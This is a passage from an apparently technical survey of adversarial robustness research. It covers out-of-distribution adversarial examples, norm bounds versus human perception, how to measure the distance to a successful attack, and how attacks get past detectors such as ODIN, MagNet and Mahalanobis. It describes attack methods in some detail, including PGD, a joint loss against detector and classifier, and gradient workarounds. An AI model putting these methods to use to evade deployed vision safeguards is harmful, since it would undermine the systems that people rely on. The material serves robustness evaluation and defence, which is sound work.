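Logos were the easier starting point even before the defence, so the defence did not create the whole gap. But it cut the success rate by a factor of about 21 for real signs and only 7.5 for logos. The average size of the change was similar for both, so larger changes do not explain why logos did better. The evidence is limited, because the 11.42% success rate represents only 16 successes in 140 attempts, all from the same seven logos. Sehwag and colleagues later made the same comparison on far more images.

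*bAdvertisement* (2022) applied a related idea to a commercial product, the Mobileye 630 PRO driver-assistance camera. The paper embedded a speed-limit sign in a printed lottery advertisement by changing one of the winning numbers, which already resembled such signs. People who see the advertisement can read the new number but have no reason to find it odd.

### Five constraints on an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit. The table lists the five constraints from tightest to loosest, with an example of each.

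| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that people cannot detect | They found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks to people like a real input | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera and guards |
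| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

A content-preserving attacker who receives a picture of a particular cat must keep that cat, while a content-constrained attacker may use any cat.

For the two tightest constraints, Gilmer and colleagues assume that the attacker is given a starting point drawn at random from the data distribution, so no OOD attack fits either category as they wrote it. But the content-preserving category is easy to extend to OOD attacks. If an attacker can reach only one shop sign beside a certain road, the attacker has to start from that sign, and people must still recognise it after the change.

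An attacker who puts up a new poster has more freedom. The poster can show any logo that looks ordinary, so it is a non-suspicious input. The drive-by test fits this category better, since the researchers chose the logos and mounted the posters themselves. The custom signs and the lottery advertisement also belong here. The pictures sent to Clarifai are content-constrained, because they must be harmless but need not show anything in particular. Noise sent to a classifier that nobody watches is unconstrained.

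Of these attackers, only the one given a shop sign has a strong reason to stay close to the starting point. The others choose their own starting points, and usually nobody will compare the result with the original. A famous logo is a partial exception because people remember what it looks like.

Even an attacker who benefits from a subtle change may not need one. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less visible attack may last longer or be easier to deny. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one, or a different starting point.

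Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether a real attacker would bother with small alterations. To make cars miss a stop sign, it is easier to knock the sign over than to compute a subtle change to it. In the out-of-distribution version, an attacker who wants a car to detect a stop sign could hang up a real one, or wear a T-shirt with a road sign printed on it, which many shops sell. An altered logo has the advantage that people nearby do not see a stop sign, so they are less likely to take it down. But lenticular prints, which Sitawarin and colleagues also made, can give the same advantage without any small change to an image. These prints show different pictures from different angles, so a driver and a camera at another height can see two different signs.

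### Does distance track what people see?

When an attacker must keep a logo recognisable, a distance bound represents that requirement well only if the logo stays recognisable in images inside the bound and becomes unrecognisable in images outside it. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that neither condition holds for the L0 distance (the number of pixels that differ) or for the L2 and L∞ distances.

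Two images can look alike even when they are far apart in L2 distance, as when one is a slightly rotated copy of the other. Sharif and colleagues reproduce images of a dog and a horse that other researchers had rotated and shifted slightly, causing a network to mistake the dog for a cat and the horse for a truck. A person still sees the same animals, but the L2 distances from the originals are at least 15.83, about nine times the largest that the usual CIFAR-10 bound allows, and at least one pixel value changes by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Photographing a logo from a slightly different angle would change the image by just as large a distance.

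To show that nearby images can look different, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people to label small pictures. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw images altered to fool a network while still resembling the originals. A third saw images about as close to the originals but altered to mislead people too. The table gives the average share of correct labels.

| Images and distance | Unaltered | Altered to look similar | Altered to mislead people |
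|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4% to 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L∞ rows of such a table depend heavily on the distance chosen. Both CIFAR-10 distances here are more than three times the usual bound of 8/255, so the results do not show that people misread images at that bound. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a lower limit might make misleading people impossible, but might also stop some real attacks.

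Small changes to an image can alter its subject. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels are changed. They also cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain print, whereas random noise of the same size would leave a plain picture of a cat. If the important object in a photograph is small, a modest L2 distance is enough to cover it up. This matters for OOD inputs too, since a company's name may occupy only a small part of a street scene.

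More recent work suggests that some CIFAR-10 images lose their content even in standard robustness tests. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a network that classified 73.71% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. People also failed to identify many of the altered images that the network got wrong. The paper calls such images invalid and argues that attacks should have to produce valid ones. This finding covers only the hardest images for a very robust network, so it does not mean that a typical altered image is unreadable.

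### What people noticed in 2025 and 2026

Newer human studies mostly test whether people notice a change. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers tried to pick the altered photograph of a face when it was shown beside the original. With changes of up to 4/255, they did no better than chance. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that people almost always missed the smallest changes but noticed larger ones fairly often.

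Attacks held to the same bound can differ greatly in how visible their changes are. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four methods, all limited to a change of 16. Each participant saw 40 images, all altered, but was told that exactly half were, and had to choose the 20 that looked most changed. Participants picked 84% of the images from one method, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because everyone had to choose half the images, the average had to be about 50%, so the figures only rank the methods and are not ordinary detection rates.

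A separate test in the same paper mixed altered and unaltered images. When the paper's own method made the alterations, people identified 42% of the altered images at a bound of 16 and 27.4% at a bound of 8.

Other studies found even larger differences between methods. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people judged single images as original or modified. They judged 57% of images from DiffAttack, which alters pictures with a generative model, to be original, compared with 11.5% and 19.2% for two attacks that change pixels directly and 91.5% for unaltered images. *IAP* (2025) tested patches, which are changes confined to one region. Its 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, spotted the altered picture 4.2% of the time with one method and 94.5% with another.

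These results are better evidence about whether a picture would arouse suspicion than about whether its content is preserved. A person may notice coloured speckle all over a logo and still read the company's name easily. For an attacker who only needs the name to stay legible, a study would have to ask people what the picture shows, as Sharif and colleagues did.

### The case for keeping a norm

Norms are practical because anyone can compute them, two laboratories will get the same number for the same pair of images, and an attack can enforce a limit exactly. A human study is slow and expensive, and its result depends on how long people look and what they expect to find.

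The choice of norm also affects whether a label is preserved. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, defends norms as convenient to implement and study, and prefers L∞ for transferring labels from one image to another. In one example, a 7 and a 9 from MNIST are only 3.21 apart in L2 distance, while a noisy copy of a digit can be farther than that from the original. The L∞ distance between the 7 and the 9 is 0.996, almost the maximum, because some pixels are black in one and white in the other. A modest L∞ bound therefore rules out swapping one for the other, whereas an L2 bound that tolerates ordinary noise might not. This advantage is limited, because Tramèr and colleagues found that people can also redraw a digit within a large L∞ bound.

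A small norm bound is also a cautious way to demonstrate a weakness. It excludes rotations, repainted backgrounds and many other changes that a real attacker could use without losing the content. If an attack succeeds within the bound, an attacker with more options can succeed too. A high success rate on OOD inputs at 8/255 is therefore good evidence that an attacker could succeed while keeping a typical logo readable.

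A distance bound is not a cautious choice for claims of safety, because even if attacks fail within the bound, the changes it excludes may still work. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes of 0.3. They altered only background pixels outside a narrow margin around the digit, with no limit on the size of the change. The digits remained readable, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. They could also fool it by drawing a random line across the image, which took a median of six tries and no knowledge of the network.

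Gilmer and colleagues report that researchers first studied the norm-bounded problem as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, hoping its solutions would apply more widely. By 2018 the best solutions essentially optimised the norm-based measure itself and did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

### Masks, perceptual distances and direct tests

When the content sits in a known part of the picture, a mask can describe better than a norm what the attacker must preserve. The background attack on MNIST protects the digit and lets the other pixels change. An attacker could do the same with a logo by protecting the lettering. For the custom signs, the mask instead marks where the attacker may paint. Masks help less with a photograph whose subject fills the frame, because there is no unimportant region to alter.

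Perceptual distances are meant to measure visibility directly. The widely used LPIPS compares a neural network's internal representations of two images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that it correlated well with how easily people noticed changes from several types of attack. Another measure, SSIM, compares local structure and gives identical images a score of 1. SSIM can have the same faults as a norm. Sharif and colleagues report an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse and its slightly turned copy, but 0.95 between a portrait and a version with another person's face swapped in.

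An earlier experiment, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), compared pixel norms, SSIM and distances inside a network with the point at which people first noticed a difference. None matched people's judgements. The closest was the pixel 3-norm, which cubes the changes instead of squaring them as L2 does.

An attacker can also target the perceptual distance. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that changes too faint for people to see can often switch which of two images is measured as closer to a third. Some researchers therefore report perceptual distances alongside a norm without treating them as proof that a change is invisible. In *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, the average LPIPS distance rises from 0.09 at an L∞ bound of 8/255 to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. *RAID* does not claim that any of these changes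 are imperceptible.

For many attackers, the most realistic test is whether the altered input still does its job. Malware, for example, must still run. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will put up with obvious cropping as long as they can follow the fight, so the changes need not be invisible or keep the video within a small distance of the original. For the moderation attack, a researcher could show the altered pictures to trained moderators and count how many the moderators clear as harmless. A printed logo needs one test of whether passers-by still recognise it and another of whether the camera gives the target class from different positions. Sitawarin and colleagues ran the camera test. They measured visibility with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and called for user studies to find out whether a better measure exists.

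## How is the distance to a successful attack measured?

Researchers can measure how far successful attacks lie from their starting points in two ways. They can fix the distance bound ε, attack many starting points and count the successes, or they can search for the smallest successful change to each starting point. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) calls the attacks used in these methods fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks, respectively.

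### Counting successes and searching for the smallest change

PGD makes the target class as probable as it can within a fixed bound, without trying to keep the change small. If the bound is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 and a change of 3 would have been enough, PGD will often use all 8, so the size of its change is a poor guide to the smallest distance at which an attack can succeed. A researcher can estimate that distance better by rerunning the attack with other bounds, for example trying 4 after a success at 8, and then 6 if 4 fails. Carlini and colleagues, in their guide to testing defences, suggest running this binary search separately for each input.

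Minimum-norm attacks adjust the distance as they run. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built a version of PGD that tightens the bound whenever the attack succeeds and loosens it otherwise.

The attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) starts from an input that the classifier already labels as the attacker wants. It takes small random steps towards the original input and keeps only those that leave the label unchanged. To attack a logo this way, a researcher could start with a photograph of a truck and move it towards the logo for as long as the classifier labels it "truck". The method needs no gradients, but it needs a great many queries. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) describes a faster attack of this kind that uses gradients to follow the boundary between two classes.

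A curve of success rate against ε connects the two methods. Recall that *r* is the smallest successful change for a given starting point and target. For *n* starting points with smallest changes *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the share that an ideal attack can defeat within ε is

$$F(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,r_i\le\varepsilon\,],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the smallest changes for five logos are 2, 3, 3, 6 and 11. The success rate is then 20% at a bound of 2, 60% at 4, 80% at 8 and 100% at 16. The median distance, 3, is the bound at which the curve passes 50%. The area above the curve equals the mean distance, which is 5.

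A researcher using a minimum-norm attack can run the search once and sort the distances to get the whole curve of accuracy against distance, while a fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each point. A few points are enough for a rough distribution of the distances. In *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, the defended network's accuracy fell by about 33 percentage points between the bounds of 8/255 and 16/255, so the attack first succeeded in that range for about 33% of the images. For about another 10%, it first succeeded between 16/255 and 32/255.

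Researchers often report robustness at only one distance bound. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of the bound, ε, but *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 robustness papers at three leading conferences gave results for a single bound. The choice of bound can change which model looks better. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under L2 attacks, and 17 moved by at least five places when the bound changed.

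When some attacks fail, averaging only the successful ones can make the network look easier to attack. If the attack succeeds on four of the five logos above but fails on the one at distance 11, the mean over the successes is 3.5. The median is safer because a researcher can count each failure as a very large distance and still get 3.

### Upper and lower bounds

If an attack turns a logo into a "stop sign" with a change of 5, the nearest success lies at a distance of 5 or less. The attack has given an upper bound on *r*. If an attack limited to a change of 5 fails, the nearest success may lie further away, or the attack may have missed one that was there. A failure therefore proves nothing about *r*, however many steps the attack took. Only a certificate gives a lower bound:

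$$\text{largest certified distance} \;<\; r_T(x) \;\le\; \text{smallest distance found}.$$

The measured success rate at a given ε, by contrast, can only be too low, because every success an attack finds is real.

For very small networks, verification can close the gap between the two bounds. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) started from a successful attack and used a verification program to search for one within a shorter distance. The program either found one or proved that none existed. They repeated this check at the midpoint of the remaining range until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001. Their network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons and classified MNIST digits, and they tried ten digits with nine targets each.

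On the normally trained network, 38 of the 90 searches finished. In those, the nearest successful attack was at an average L∞ distance of 0.038 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.042 for a strong gradient attack. The gradient attack came within about 12% of the true minimum on average, which is good evidence that such attacks can be used to measure distance fairly well. In many single cases, though, the true distance was 30% or 40% smaller because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, and starting from random points nearby did not help much. The searches started from ordinary digits, so the average gap may be different for logos or noise.

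Exact search quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that the same kind of program could take a few hours to check one input on a network with 300 hidden neurons. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) made the search 100 to 1,000 times faster, still on small networks, and used the exact distances to evaluate certificates that take less computation. The certified distances fell well short of the true ones, and the gap grew with network depth. A low certified distance can therefore result from a weak proof method even when the network is robust.

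A certificate also covers only the inputs it was computed for, as Carlini and colleagues point out. Proofs for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would give no lower bound for any logo.

### A linear example

In a linear classifier the smallest distance has an exact formula, which shows how much depends on the norm. Suppose a classifier has two classes and receives 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Let

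$$s(x)=w\cdot x+b$$

be the logit of the target class minus the logit of the other class. At the starting point *s* is −0.5, so the attacker has to raise it by 0.5. Every weight in *w* is either 0.01 or −0.01, and no pixel value is so close to 0 or 1 that it runs out of room.

Under an L∞ bound the attacker can change every value by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72. Under an L2 bound the best direction is along *w* itself, and each unit of distance raises the score by the L2 norm of the weights, √3072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.554. The smallest distances are

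$$r_\infty=\frac{0.5}{30.72}\approx 0.0163\approx\frac{4.2}{255},\qquad r_2=\frac{0.5}{0.554}\approx 0.90.$$

If the same L2 weight norm is spread over only 30 pixel values and the other 3,042 weights are zero, each of the 30 weights is about 0.101 in size. The L2 distance is still 0.90 because the L2 norm has not changed. But the absolute weights now add up to only 3.04, so the L∞ distance becomes 0.5/3.04 ≈ 0.165, or about 42/255.

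At the usual L∞ bound of 8/255, an attack on the spread-out classifier succeeds and an attack on the concentrated one cannot. The nearest successful attack on the concentrated classifier is ten times further away in L∞, but the same distance away in L2. Real comparisons also depend on the norm. *Auto-ART* reports that testing under a single norm hid a gap of 23.5 percentage points in worst-case results.

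For small changes to its input, a neural network is approximately linear, with its gradient in place of *w*. Scionis and colleagues use this formula with the gradient to choose the first bound to try in their attack.

### Three meanings of "spread"

Sehwag and colleagues say that distance bounds are needed to measure "the spread of successful OOD adversarial examples in the input space". "Spread" could mean the distance from one starting point to the nearest successful example, the share of starting points that have a successful example nearby, or the size of the whole set of successful inputs, as a volume or a number of dimensions.

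A success rate within a fixed bound measures only the share of starting points with a successful input nearby. If PGD succeeds on 90% of photographs at a bound of 8, at least 90% of them have a successful input within that distance. The result does not show whether the nearest one lies at 1 or at 7. It also does not show what share of the inputs around each photograph would succeed, since PGD stops after finding one.

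Even if that region contains a successful attack, almost all the points in it can be failures. In the linear example with 3,072 equal weights, changing every value by 4.2/255 in the right direction is enough. If each value instead moves by 8/255, nearly twice as far, in a direction chosen by a coin toss, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.017. The required change is 0.5, about 29 times as large, so random changes would practically never succeed. For the same reason, adding noise to logos and watching the classifier's answers is no substitute for an attack.

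The size of the whole successful set doesn't determine how close it lies to a logo. If the set consisted of countless thin sheets running through the space of images, it could have almost no volume and still pass close to every logo. A single large lump in a region of random-looking images could have much more volume and be far from any logo.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure size directly. They studied the confident region of each class, meaning all inputs to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they drew images of uniform random noise and followed the gradient until each one entered the region. They then computed the participation ratio of the samples,

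$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of 3,072 perpendicular directions. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along a single line and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real images of one class.

The way the samples were made accounts for part of this enormous contrast. Uniform noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio is 3,072. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confidently classify a noise image as a cat, the altered images are still almost pure noise and must have a ratio near 3,072. For undefended networks, the high dimension therefore partly reflects the short distance from noise.

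Salvatore and colleagues also measured how far each noise image had moved. They describe this as an upper bound on the distance from the starting image to the region, because following the gradient may not lead to the region's nearest point.

### Targets and confidence thresholds

An OOD attack has a particular target, and the distance can differ greatly between targets. In the linear example, a target that trails by 5 is ten times as far away as one that trails by 0.5.

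Sehwag and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Gaussian noise with a bound of 8. The attack succeeded 87.9% of the time with random targets but only 7.1% of the time with the least-likely target. Each random target was one of the nine classes the network had not already chosen, so it was the least-likely class about one time in nine. If the attack succeeded in 7.1% of those cases, it must have succeeded in about 98% of the others to reach 87.9% overall. Almost every noise image was therefore close to eight of the nine classes and far from the ninth, or at least PGD could not find a way to the ninth. Neither published rate shows this by itself, so a report of distances should state how the researcher chose the targets.

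The distance also depends on the confidence that an attack must reach. So far in the linear example, the target class's logit only had to exceed the other class's, which takes the confidence just past 0.5. A confidence of 0.9 requires a lead of ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in the logits. The attacker then has to raise the score by 2.70 instead of 0.5, and the L∞ distance grows from 4.2/255 to about 22/255.

A confidence threshold makes sense when a detector rejects classifications below a certain confidence, but it is harder to justify when comparing models whose overall confidence differs. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust CIFAR-10 networks are only 60% to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. A threshold of 0.9 therefore requires a robust network to be more confident about an altered noise image than it typically is about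 a real photograph. Robust networks' lower overall confidence probably accounts for some of the extra distance the researchers found for them, although the results do not show how much.

### Weak attacks

The distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest distance that would succeed, so a weak attack makes any network look more robust. Scionis and colleagues observe that a high score may reflect a strong defence or a poor attack, and that the score alone is not enough to tell which.

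Two implementations of the same attack can give very different distances. Cinà and colleagues summarise a benchmark of 102 attack implementations on nine networks. They score each implementation from 0 to 100% by how close its results come to the best results from all the attacks combined. A popular improved version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A researcher using the second library would have greatly overestimated the distances without making any visible mistake. The best known result is only an upper bound on the minimum distance, so even an attack that scores near 100% may not find the true minimum.

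Running several attacks helps if the researcher combines their results for each input. Suppose ten attacks each defeat a different tenth of the logos. The best single attack has a success rate of 10%, but together the attacks defeat every logo. In *New CleverHans Feature*, Goodfellow (2018) recommends keeping the best result for each input before averaging. For distances, this means taking the smallest change that any attack found for that input.

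To check whether a single attack has run for long enough, Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the success rate rises. They also advise starting from random points near the original, which can shorten the distance by about 10%. Step size matters particularly when the bound is large, since 20 steps of size 2 cannot move any pixel value by more than 40, even if the bound is 255.

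### Hidden gradients and the unbounded check

Taking more steps does not help an attack if the gradient gives no useful direction. A defence may round the pixel values, which leaves no usable gradient, or alter the input at random, which makes the gradient differ each time. In very deep computations the gradient can also shrink to nothing or grow out of control. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on such effects. Its attacks replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation, or averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely, which showed that successful inputs already existed close to the starting points.

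An unbounded attack can expose this problem, because it should succeed on nearly every input. Sehwag and colleagues ran one against a confidence-calibrated detector, which uses a network trained to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it receives an OOD input. They set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of real CIFAR-10 images. When they attacked ImageNet photographs with PGD, the detector missed 46.4% of them at a bound of 8 and 47.5% at 16. When they removed the bound, the miss rate still did not approach 100%.

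A perfect unbounded attack would raise the detector's miss rate to 100%, because it could swap each photograph for a CIFAR-10 picture that the detector accepts. PGD must therefore have failed to find some successful attacks. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network gives PGD uninformative gradients. They add that the usual remedies do not apply, because the problem is in the trained network and not in a processing step that an attacker could approximate.

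After the failed check, the 46.4% is still a valid lower bound on the true miss rate at a bound of 8, but it is no longer a reasonable estimate of that rate. The tiny rise after the bound doubled is another warning sign. The experiment does not support Sehwag and colleagues' description of this detector as "somewhat robust". A better test would be an attack that starts from a truck picture the detector accepts and moves towards the ImageNet photograph, because it would have a successful input from the first step.

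Passing the check proves much less than failing it. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) tested four defences for five common signs of hidden gradients, including an unbounded attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time, and found none clearly present. Against one of the defences, Sense, the unbounded attack succeeded every time and PGD succeeded 40.14% of the time at the ordinary bound. The paper still concludes that earlier tests had overestimated these defences, because one part of the loss dominated the gradient and misdirected the attack. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) similarly found that a defence that adds random noise inside the network showed none of the five signs but was vulnerable to an attack that averaged the gradient over the noise.

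## How near are successful attacks in undefended models and behind detectors?

In a network with ordinary training and no detector, successful attacks lie very close to almost any image. Sehwag and colleagues attacked such a CIFAR-10 network with PGD, using random target classes and L∞ bounds of up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The share of attacks that reached their target class rose quickly to 100%, both from CIFAR-10 test images and from OOD starting points.

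Both success rates reach 100% within the bound, so they do not show whether the nearest successful attack lies closer to a test image or to an unrelated photograph. Sehwag and colleagues measured some of these distances directly while testing a defence called feature squeezing.

### ODIN and confidence-calibrated training

An attacker facing an OOD detector must also get past the detector, which could make the nearest successful attack lie further from its starting point. ODIN, a detector from 2018, first changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence, which tends to raise it more for in-distribution inputs than for OOD ones. It then divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, applies softmax, and rejects the input if the largest resulting probability is below a threshold.

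Sehwag and colleagues ran ODIN with a temperature of 1,000. Suppose the top class leads each of the nine others by 20 in the logits for one image and by 30 for another. Ordinary softmax gives both images a confidence of practically 1, so no threshold can separate them. Dividing the logits by 1,000 first gives confidences of 0.1018 and 0.1027, which are close but which a threshold can separate. ODIN's score therefore keeps rising with the lead after ordinary confidence has levelled off. An attacker who gives the target class a large enough lead will pass the detector as well as fool the classifier.

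The confidence-calibrated detector described earlier applies a threshold to the classifier's ordinary confidence. A second network generates images that lie between the classes, and the classifier learns from them to give low confidence to OOD inputs.

Both detectors worked fairly well on unaltered inputs. ODIN missed less than 22% of the images in every OOD collection, and the calibrated classifier missed 16.5% of ImageNet images and 11.7% of VOC12 images. The table gives the miss rates after a PGD attack with random targets, with each threshold set so that 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass.

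| Starting points | ODIN, ε = 8 | ODIN, ε = 16 | Calibrated, ε = 8 | Calibrated, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

For about 69% of the ImageNet photographs, an input that ODIN accepts lies within a distance of 8, and for another 29% the attack first found one between 8 and 16. The true distances may be shorter, because the attack minimised the cross-entropy loss, which can hardly fall any further once the target's confidence is close to 1, while ODIN's score still depends on the size of the target's lead over the other classes.

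ODIN's success with noise depended on the classifier. The figures of 0% and 4.2% come from a DenseNet classifier. When Sehwag and colleagues used ODIN with a wide residual network instead, it missed close to 100% of the altered noise images.

Because the calibrated classifier failed the unbounded check described earlier, its nearly flat miss rates are a poor guide to where successful attacks lie.

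### Feature squeezing and MagNet

Two further defences are designed to detect altered images. Feature squeezing makes simplified copies of the input, for example by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing fine detail, and compares the classifier's outputs on the original and the copies. A large disagreement suggests an attack. To get a usable gradient, Sehwag and colleagues applied the squeezing when computing the output but treated it as changing nothing when computing the gradient.

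On the CIFAR-10 network this attack succeeded every time, from all six kinds of starting point, so the average distances do not leave out any difficult images. The mean L2 distance was 1.24 from CIFAR-10 images and 1.00, about 19% less, from ImageNet photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these distances are equivalent to changing every value by about 5.7 and 4.6 steps out of 255. The distances could be shorter in the same network without feature squeezing.

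The gap was much larger on a network trained on handwritten digits, where the mean distance was 5.67 for attacks starting from digits and 2.12 for those starting from CIFAR-10 images. Success rates were again similar, at 98.1% and 99.2%. Apparently, a digit must change a lot before this network mistakes it for another digit, while a photograph can reach a digit class with less than half as much change.

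OOD inputs were sometimes harder to attack than in-distribution ones. With feature squeezing on an ImageNet network, attacks succeeded for 85.1% of ImageNet images but only 25.0% of noise images and 3.12% of handwritten digits.

MagNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learns from the classifier's training data, so it should reconstruct similar images well and others badly. MagNet rejects an image that differs too much from its reconstruction. Sehwag and colleagues added this difference to the attacker's loss, so that the attack would reduce it while moving the image toward the target class.

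For CIFAR-10, MagNet offered little protection at a bound of 8. Attacks succeeded for 90.1% of test images, 92.5% to 97.3% of photographs from the three OOD collections, and 93.9% of noise images, but only 18.0% of handwritten digits. The MNIST version was far more resistant to OOD attacks. At an L∞ bound of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, attacks starting from digits succeeded 32.3% of the time, and those starting from OOD inputs at most 1.2%.

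The attacks failed because the OOD inputs began with a reconstruction error around ten times MagNet's threshold. The attacker had to bring that error below the threshold and also reach the target class, within the same bound. When Sehwag and colleagues moved pixel values close to zero before the attack, to match the black background of most digits, the success rate rose from 0 to as much as 12%. An attacker free to choose the starting point could go further and begin with something that already looks like a scanned page.

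### Attacking the detector and the classifier together

In 2020, several of the same researchers tested a wider range of OOD detectors with an attack built for the purpose. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, took six detectors and a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Each detector can be written as a number *D*(*x*) that should be large for OOD inputs, with a threshold above which it rejects them. The attacker then solves

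$$\min_{x}\; \lambda\, D(x)+\ell(f(x),T),$$

where *x* must stay within an L∞ distance of 8 from the starting point and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss for the target class. The weight λ balances the two aims. If λ is too small, the image may reach the target class but fail to pass the detector, and if λ is too large, it may pass the detector in the wrong class. Song and colleagues tried several weights and reported the best results.

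An attack counted as successful only if the detector accepted the image and the classifier gave it the target class. The table compares this joint success rate with the share of unaltered images that each detector missed. Every figure comes from 1,000 images.

| Detector | What it measures | ImageNet, unaltered: missed | ImageNet, altered: joint success | Gaussian noise, altered: joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
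| ODIN | Adjusted confidence | 24.7% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Network Agnostophobia | Confidence, after training on sample OOD images to be unsure about them | 22.2% | 97.1% | 45.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | Similar, with a different extra loss | 31.1% | 100.0% | 71.2% |
| Mahalanobis | Distance in feature space to the nearest class, allowing for the spread of each class | 7.3% | 87.1% | 0.0% |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 53.5% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
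| Deep-SVDD | Whether features fall outside a sphere fitted around the training data | 58.6% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

Features are the numbers a network computes from an image in its inner layers, and feature space is the space of all possible lists of these numbers. The Mahalanobis detector performed best of the six on unaltered ImageNet photographs, but attacks within a bound of 8 still got 87.1% of them past it and assigned to the class the attacker wanted.

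Song and colleagues started attacks from four collections of meaningful images against the six detectors, giving 24 combinations. The joint success rate was above 90% in 20 of them. The autoencoder with handwritten digits was the only combination in which no attack succeeded. When the attacks started from noise, the rate exceeded 90% in only 2 of 12 combinations. Uniform noise, in which every pixel value is equally likely, was a harder starting point than Gaussian noise for every detector that the attack could beat at all.

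The attack never succeeded against the Mahalanobis or autoencoder detector from either kind of noise. The nearest successes may lie well beyond a distance of 8, or the attack may have missed nearer ones. The autoencoder detector follows MagNet's design, but in a separate experiment MagNet let through 93.9% of attacks from noise on CIFAR-10. The two experiments used different classifiers and may have used thresholds of different strictness, so neither figure is much evidence about autoencoders in general.

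ODIN's miss rate on ImageNet photographs at a bound of 8 was 68.8% in 2019 and 100% in 2020. The later attack targeted the detector directly, but it was also run against a different network, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. The earlier distances for ODIN are probably somewhat too long.

Some images were already at zero distance from acceptance because the detectors accepted them without any changes. The Mahalanobis detector accepted 76.5% of unaltered photographs from the internet, the autoencoder 93.6% and Deep-SVDD 97.9%. An attacker who only wanted to pass these detectors could usually submit a photograph as it was. An attacker who also wanted to choose the class would need to alter it.

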